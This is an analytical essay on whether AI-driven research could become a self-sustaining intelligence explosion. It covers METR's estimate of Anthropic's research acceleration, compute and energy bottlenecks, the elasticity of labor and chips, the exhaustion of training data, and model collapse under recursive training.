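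A narrow acceleration may also be short. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. If it makes that step 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.5. Overall efficiency has then not quite doubled, and improving that step further gains almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", during which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds temporarily.

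But progress in narrow fields may spread to others. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score could discover a much better way of learning, such as an algorithm that needs few examples and keeps updating the model's weights while people are using it. That discovery would also help in fields where no computer can check the answers. Whether narrow acceleration becomes broad therefore depends on what the better algorithms are, which nobody can predict from the equations.

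### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most direct evidence from inside a company on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

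METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

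Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

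METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration is a judgment, not a measurement. The benchmark tasks are also mostly ones a computer can check, as Salvaggio objected, so the results are better evidence of a narrow acceleration than a broad one.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions include its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging whether further improvements will get easier or harder.

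Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic has to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research has to be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, read the report as showing that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

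An earlier disagreement shows how little such a threshold can settle. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The later estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be meaningful.

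Anthropic's threshold also measures how fast progress is, not whether progress would keep speeding up if staff and computing power stopped growing, which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A company can double its pace without meeting that condition, as the chain reaction with a *k* of 0.6 shows. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. However, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

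### What a few years of data can show

More precise measurements would be of limited help, because the possible growth curves are hard to tell apart until much of the growth has happened. In the table, efficiency after one year was 2.5 times its starting level if growth was going to slow down, 2.7 times if it was going to stay exponential, and 3.1 times if it was going to become infinite in year five. METR's confidence interval for a change in the pace is far wider than these differences.

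A growth rate can keep rising without capability ever becoming infinite. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it will grow about 310-fold in a year but still be finite on every later date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, faster-than-exponential growth always becomes infinite in finite time, but that isn't true of every equation. If dA/dt = A × log(A) instead, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

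*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that observations over a limited period cannot settle whether growth becomes infinite, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement. Slow growth can speed up later, and a promising start can run into a barrier. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither shows how long r will keep that value. In Burtsev's model, R can start above 1 and fall below it as research gets harder, and a new kind of architecture could raise it again.

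Burtsev adds that the speed of progress alone does not show whether gains are amplifying themselves. A company with an R below 1 can progress quickly by spending heavily on people and chips, while one with an R just above 1 may show almost no acceleration at first.

The choice of measure also causes confusion. In arguing against rapid growth, Thorstad cites work showing that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. A measure can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite, but it may be no better at anything else. METR's measure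 of task length, which Naam compared with company records, has a similar weakness.

Measuring a single company may also miss the most important feedback. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, too low to sustain an acceleration alone, but each also gains 0.4 units for every unit the other improves, through papers, shared tools and employees who change jobs. If both improve by one unit, each improves by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, so together they are above the threshold. This supports Hanson's expectation that a whole industry might speed up together, and it means an accurate assessment of Anthropic alone could still miss a self-sustaining acceleration.

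Better evidence would have to come from several development cycles at several companies. Burtsev recommends measuring how strongly gains feed back into research and how quickly the research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. But companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret, as the redactions in METR's report show.

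## Whether computing power and energy hold the process back

A company with a million artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas. Theory rarely predicts whether a new way of training a language model will work, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. This takes experimental compute, the computing power spent on trying out research ideas rather than on training or running the final model. Jones's growth equation has no term for it, so a shortage of chips never slows the artificial researchers in it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a newer model, also leaves experiments out, so it cannot show when a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

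### How companies use their chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share that went to the final training runs of released models at only 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

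The other 90%, often described as experiments, also includes generating training data and training models that were never released. The $5 billion is partly a guess too. OpenAI's accounts spread its research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the reported figure of $1 billion. Without that doubling, the final runs would still account for only about 12% of the total.

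Chips used for AI research could serve customers instead. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. In 10 of the interviews, this conflict came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One researcher thought $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But a company that uses its chips for research gives up revenue it could have spent on more chips.

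### How far labor can replace chips

More researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to some extent, by choosing experiments more carefully or stopping the bad ones early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily one input can take the place of another. A common formula for the pace of research is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labor, and the two halves give them equal weight. Suppose that all three quantities are 1 today. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

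Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labor makes research 1.8 times as fast. Since 1/L can never fall below zero, even unlimited labor at most doubles the pace. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), and a million times as much labor makes research a thousand times as fast.

| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
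| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits how fast research can go. The maximum speedup is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. The same value in AI research would limit it to five or six times its present speed. Research would then slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

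The table assumes that labor and chips are in balance today. If a company already has more chips than its researchers can use well, more labor would help more than the table shows, at least at first. If its researchers are already waiting for chips, more labor would help less than the table shows.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that decade, and how companies responded should show how well computing and staff can replace each other.

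Suppose that computing falls to half its price relative to labor. If companies respond by using twice as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use more than twice as much, σ is higher. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the line

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the cost of an employee and r the price of computing. The slope came out at 2.58, which means that halving the relative price led companies to use six times as much computing per employee. On this estimate, labor can replace chips easily, so a fixed supply of chips would not stop an explosion.

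Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. The same data therefore support both extremes, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

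The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run was constant. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

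The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. Even at 0.89 the bottleneck would be mild, because with equal weights the ceiling is about 270 times the present pace.

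Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve both.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case for a software explosion, replies to the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He argues that researchers need experiments, and that chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

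This changes the mathematics more than one might expect. Let F(K, L) be the research effort that comes from combining experiments and labor. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = δ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1 − β)

If K stays fixed and σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. But the bottleneck disappears if better algorithms raise both the number of experiments and the number of artificial researchers in proportion to A. Effort then also rises in proportion to A, whatever σ is, because doubling both inputs doubles effort. The exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β, as in the version without experiments.

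The argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Companies use much of their gain in efficiency to build more capable models, and a test that took 1% of a company's chips before the gain still takes 1% after it. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that progress does not depend only on such experiments. But the number of researchers and the total amount of computing both rose enormously in the same years, so it does not show that labor alone could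 have sustained the progress.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee than if everyone were of median ability. A company can also switch to whichever kind of research needs the fewest chips, such as work on better scaffolds.

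Part of Davidson's case is a judgment about what abundant labor could achieve. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a limited supply of chips would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40%. He thinks a smaller burst is more likely. In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Tom Houlden give a probability of about 60% that software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it will compress more than ten.

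The strongest evidence that computing power does hold the process back comes from Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab. He reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. If so, a laboratory that could run only small tests would tend to find improvements that help only small models.

There is a related problem even after researchers have found the right algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability is

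C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000, and any further rise in A does nothing until the company gets more chips. Research by Gundlach and colleagues does show that past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. However, companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without them. Artificial researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a good reason to look, though nobody knows what they would find.

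### Chips, power and money in late 2026

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but that number is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The data show some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, while the processors themselves were in better supply.

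The supply of artificial labor is growing faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Labor is therefore becoming abundant relative to experimental compute, which is when the value of σ matters most.

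Customers also want those chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough estimate in which the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year.

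The leading AI companies have grown faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The companies can keep this up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But if a company has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its computing grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises by 60% a year. Within five years it would need every AI chip in the world, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the whole buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

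Electricity is less of a hard limit than headlines suggest, but connecting it takes time. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared the demand to that of New York State. Individual sites are growing even faster than the total, with the record size doubling every seven months since August 2024. Data centers also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

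Opinions differ on whether money will run out first. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it as high as $50 billion. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had tripled in a year to over $40 billion. But OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so growth still depends on investors. The big cloud companies are also reaching the limit of what they can pay for themselves. In June, their capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

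Chinese companies show what happens when a capable laboratory cannot buy the chips it wants. Many have used Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, but since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. That month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centers entirely. Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

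The Moonshot report fits the view that chips limit progress even when the researchers stay the same. However, it relies on unnamed sources and describes an expectation. It also doesn't give the share of computing the company would lose, which is needed to estimate σ. With equal weights, the pace would halve if the company lost three quarters of its experimental compute when σ is 1, or two thirds when σ is 0.5. A longer gap could also come from slower final training runs, or from using the remaining chips to serve customers.

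### How far away the physical limits are

Machines also start out less energy-efficient than brains. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains, though it does less thinking than 50 million people. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how much the brain computes, and estimates vary widely. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, but considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

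The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on Carlsmith's central estimate the site matches 700,000 brains but uses as much power as 55 million brains, which makes the brain about 80 times as efficient. On his low estimate, the site matches 70 million brains and is slightly more efficient than the brain. On his high estimate, it matches only 7,000. These figures are for chips running at peak speed, but Denain and Wu assume that chips typically reach 15 to 35% of their peak during the main stage of training.

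Physics sets a limit on how efficient ordinary computers can become. A bit has two possible values before a computer erases it and one afterward, so erasing it reduces the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

which is known as Landauer's bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit. The New Carlisle site uses around 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, or about 550 million times as much.

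That comparison overstates the room for improvement, because an operation on two numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, a rough guess, the remaining room for improvement is a factor of about 550,000. Chips of the present type would stop improving much sooner, since they also lose energy in their wires and through leakage. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that such chips could become only about 200 times as efficient as they were then. Going further would require a different technology. One candidate is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so could in principle get below Landauer's bound, but nobody has built a practical large machine of this kind.

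The brain is also far from the bound. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit per operation. Evolution therefore did not come close to the limits of what physics allows, which supports Chalmers's guess that people are nowhere near the physical limits, at least for energy.

For the next several years, factory output will limit computing power much more than physics will. If the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes two and a half years to rise tenfold. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars pays for about 26 gigawatts of data centers. They would use as much power as 1.3 billion human brains, but at New Carlisle's efficiency and on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, they would do the computing of only about 17 million. Unlike a person, who can never get a second brain,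 an AI company can order more chips every year, but it has to wait for them to be made. Artificial researchers can make a lot of progress in the meantime if they can learn enough from small experiments. If they need near-frontier experiments, their progress will depend largely on how fast people can build chip factories, power plants and data centers.

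## Whether a system can supply its own training data

More chips are of limited use without more training data, because getting the best model from a given amount of computing requires enlarging the model and its data together. A hundred times as much computing calls for about ten times as much text, but the amount people write doesn't grow to match. A system that keeps improving itself would therefore have to find other data or make its own. People don't face this limit, since no one lives long enough to run out of things to read.

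### The stock of human text

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They think Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds several hundred trillion tokens. Their median estimate is 510 trillion (95% confidence interval 130 to 2,100 trillion).

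Only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough for training. On the other hand, a model can go over the same text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the good text by three to five. The two corrections roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives

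10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

so the text would run out in about 2028. The published 80% confidence interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

The date also depends on how companies train. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than an equally capable large one, so many companies use more text than the ideal ratio. If they use five times as much, the stock lasts until 2027, and if they use a hundred times as much, it ran out in 2025. Earlier forecasts have also been wrong. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised this after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm.

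Progress would not stop when the text ran out, because a company could keep enlarging its models on a fixed amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues think this would be worth up to another hundredfold increase in computing before the gains leveled off. But the shortage could grow quickly. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) calculates that after the next hundredfold increase, the available text would cover only about 10% of the ideal amount. Languages other than English have less text to begin with. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of the web, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national training datasets by 2028.

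### What companies use instead

The simplest response is to reuse the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes faded quickly. Companies can also have a model paraphrase the text, or train a new model on an older one's outputs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that all of these methods help, but less so as models get larger, which is a problem because the largest models need the most data.

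Some AI companies are looking for human writing that is not on the web. TMTPost's *AI Companies Are Snapping Up Old Books in Bulk* (2026), a Chinese report, describes single orders of 1,000 to 1 million used books. Others pay for reinforcement learning environments, which give a model a task, somewhere to work on it and an automatic score, so that the model learns from its own attempts. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

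Much of the rest is synthetic data, meaning data that a model has generated. Anthropic lists it among the training material for Claude Fable 5, alongside text from the internet and public and private datasets. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities used models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, containing about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning, answers and other exercises, or roughly a thousand tokens for every original one.

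A model with 600 million weights trained on this material alone scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two identical models trained on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model trained on far more text. It did much worse on tests of broad general knowledge, because rewriting an article a thousand times adds no facts that the article left out. (When the researchers simply prompted one large model for questions, these became monotonous, so they had to force variety by randomly choosing the type of question, the difficulty and the imagined user.)

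This system does not yet supply its own training data, because the model that wrote the questions was about twenty times as large as the one that learned from them, and an even stronger model had supplied examples for it to imitate. For recursive self-improvement, the best model must also learn from material produced without a better model's help.

### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output can get steadily worse. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It happens even in a model with only two parameters.

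Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with an average of 170 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100. A simple model of heights consists of just the average and the variance. We draw 100 heights from this model and use their average and variance as the next model. We then repeat the process with each new model.

Each sample's average lies in the middle of that particular sample, so the sampled heights are slightly closer to it, on the whole, than to the true average. The measured variance is therefore a little too small. With *n* samples, its expected value is (1 − 1/*n*) times the previous variance, or 99% when *n* is 100. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

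100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

A typical run ends even lower, at about 13, because a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high pull up the expected value. The model's average height also shifts at random with each generation, and after 100 generations it is typically about 8 centimeters from the true average.

When language models are trained on samples of earlier models' output, rare features of the language disappear first. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of a model's output will be missing from most samples of 500 words. If the next model is trained on such a sample and reproduces only what is in it, neither that model nor its successors can produce the word.

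Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its predecessor, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Zenil notes in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) that Shumailov's team found simple statistical models also lose rare cases when trained this way.

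*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that the worst results come from throwing away the old data each time. If each generation instead trains on the original data plus everything generated since, collapse does not occur. In the height example, the second batch of samples makes up half of the pile, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each new batch moves the average less than the one before. The variance of the error in the average grows in proportion to

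1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

and so never exceeds 1.64 times what it was after the first fit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider family of statistical models. The table compares three ways of training the height model for 100 generations.

| Each generation trains on | Expected variance at the end | Typical error in the average |
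|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 37 | 8 cm |
| 90 samples from the latest model and 10 newly measured people | 95 | 2.2 cm |
| The original 100 people and all samples so far | 98 | 1.3 cm |

In the last case, only 1% of the final heights come from real people, all measured at the start. This method also uses the most resources, since the data have grown to 10,000 heights by then.

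*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. However, it compares mixed data with the same amount of purely real data and finds the mixture worse, while the studies of accumulated data test whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Both results can be true. A company that has run out of real text can only add synthetic data or add nothing, so the comparison with more real text doesn't apply to it.

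### Zenil's theorem

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, argues that model collapse rules out an intelligence explosion driven by today's kind of language model. His mathematics describes a sequence of models. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the distribution of what model *t* produces. The next model trains on a finite sample from the mixture

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

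where αₜ is the share of fresh real data. Zenil assumes that a truly self-improving system would eventually rely on its own output, so that αₜ falls toward zero.

If αₜ is zero, the expected entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, falls in every round, much as the variance does in the height example. If αₜ only approaches zero, the average output μₜ follows

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + noise

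where μ_P is the true average. The middle term pulls the model back toward the truth. As αₜ vanishes, so does the pull, and the errors add up to a random walk. Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality, a rule from information theory which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If each model knows about the world only through its predecessor, it cannot know more than the predecessor did. Training several models on one another's output doesn't help for long, because anything that all of them have missed stays missing.

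The result depends heavily on the supply of real data shrinking toward zero. Zenil also proves that if αₜ stays fixed at any level above zero and the model can represent any distribution exactly, the sequence converges to the true distribution. With 10% real data in each round, about 0.5% of the original error would remain after 50 rounds. Real models have limited capacity and samples are finite, so some error would persist, but it would not keep growing.

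Real training does not meet this condition, because companies still add human text and keep the data they already have. Even a falling share of real data does not necessarily cause collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the real share also approaches zero, yet the error stays bounded. A fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but is not required. Zenil's equations do not produce this result because each model learns only from its immediate predecessor and the fresh data.

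Another assumption matters more for self-improvement. In the equations, the model's outputs go into the next training set unselected, mistakes included. Companies often select them, as in the STaR method, which keeps only attempts that reach the right answer. Suppose that a model solves a certain type of problem 20% of the time and tries each problem ten times. The chance of at least one correct solution is

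1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

so a reliable checker can collect correct solutions to almost nine in ten of the problems from a model that is usually wrong. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it no longer implies stagnation, because the checker's verdicts are a source of information outside the model. The method does have a limit. If the model never solves a problem, the checker has nothing to keep.

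Entropy can fall because a model has improved, as when it used to spread its guesses over ten answers and now gives the right one. But selection tends to reduce variety, and a model that always solves problems the same way may be less likely to find the unusual solution a harder problem needs.

Zenil accepts that programs such as AlphaZero improved without outside data, but says that this required a perfect checker, which the rules of a game provide and open-ended fields do not. A learned checker can collapse in the same way as the model it checks, and a model can learn to exploit a crude fixed one. Zenil's negative conclusion therefore exempts systems whose truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". This large exemption covers much of programming and formal mathematics, and a good deal of AI research consists of programming. It is also unclear why a checker has to be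 perfect. In the STaR example, a checker that sometimes passed a wrong solution would still produce a training set much more accurate than the model's own output.

The biggest problem with applying the theorem to an intelligence explosion is that it assumes a system that doesn't need people is also cut off from the world. A laboratory run entirely by machines would need no new human writing, but it could still run experiments, and the measurements would be fresh real data. Human science would also stagnate if scientists only read one another's papers. A later version of Zenil's paper comes close to this view, saying that what matters is whether an idea survives "a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs". The theorem is a good argument against an intelligence explosion in a system that only imitates itself, but few people expect one from such a system.

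### Self-made simulators with exact answers

A checker is most useful where ordinary data cannot exist. Nobody can observe how large a patient's tumor would have been on a different drug, so no dataset contains the true answer. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses language models to write small simulated systems in which such questions have exact answers.

Each simulator is a structural causal model, a set of rules that says how every variable depends on its causes and on some hidden circumstances. Suppose that a drug raises the level of a blocking protein, which shrinks a tumor:

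blocker = 2 × dose + *u*

tumor = 10 − blocker + *v*

Here *u* and *v* stand for everything else that differs between patients. One patient who took no drug has a blocker level of 1 and a tumor of size 8, so *u* must be 1 and *v* must be −1. With a dose of 2, the same patient would have had a blocker level of 5 and a tumor of size 4. A computer can work this out by running the code, however many variables there are. A model can then practice on the question and receive a correct score.

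Language models make mistakes when they write a large simulator all at once, so Astorga and colleagues had them add one variable at a time and check the code after each addition. They also had models translate the programs into prose, so a model could practice on written problems whose answers the code had already computed. Most of the practice used variables with meaningless four-letter names, so the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. What it learned still carried over to unfamiliar medical questions and to tests written by other researchers.

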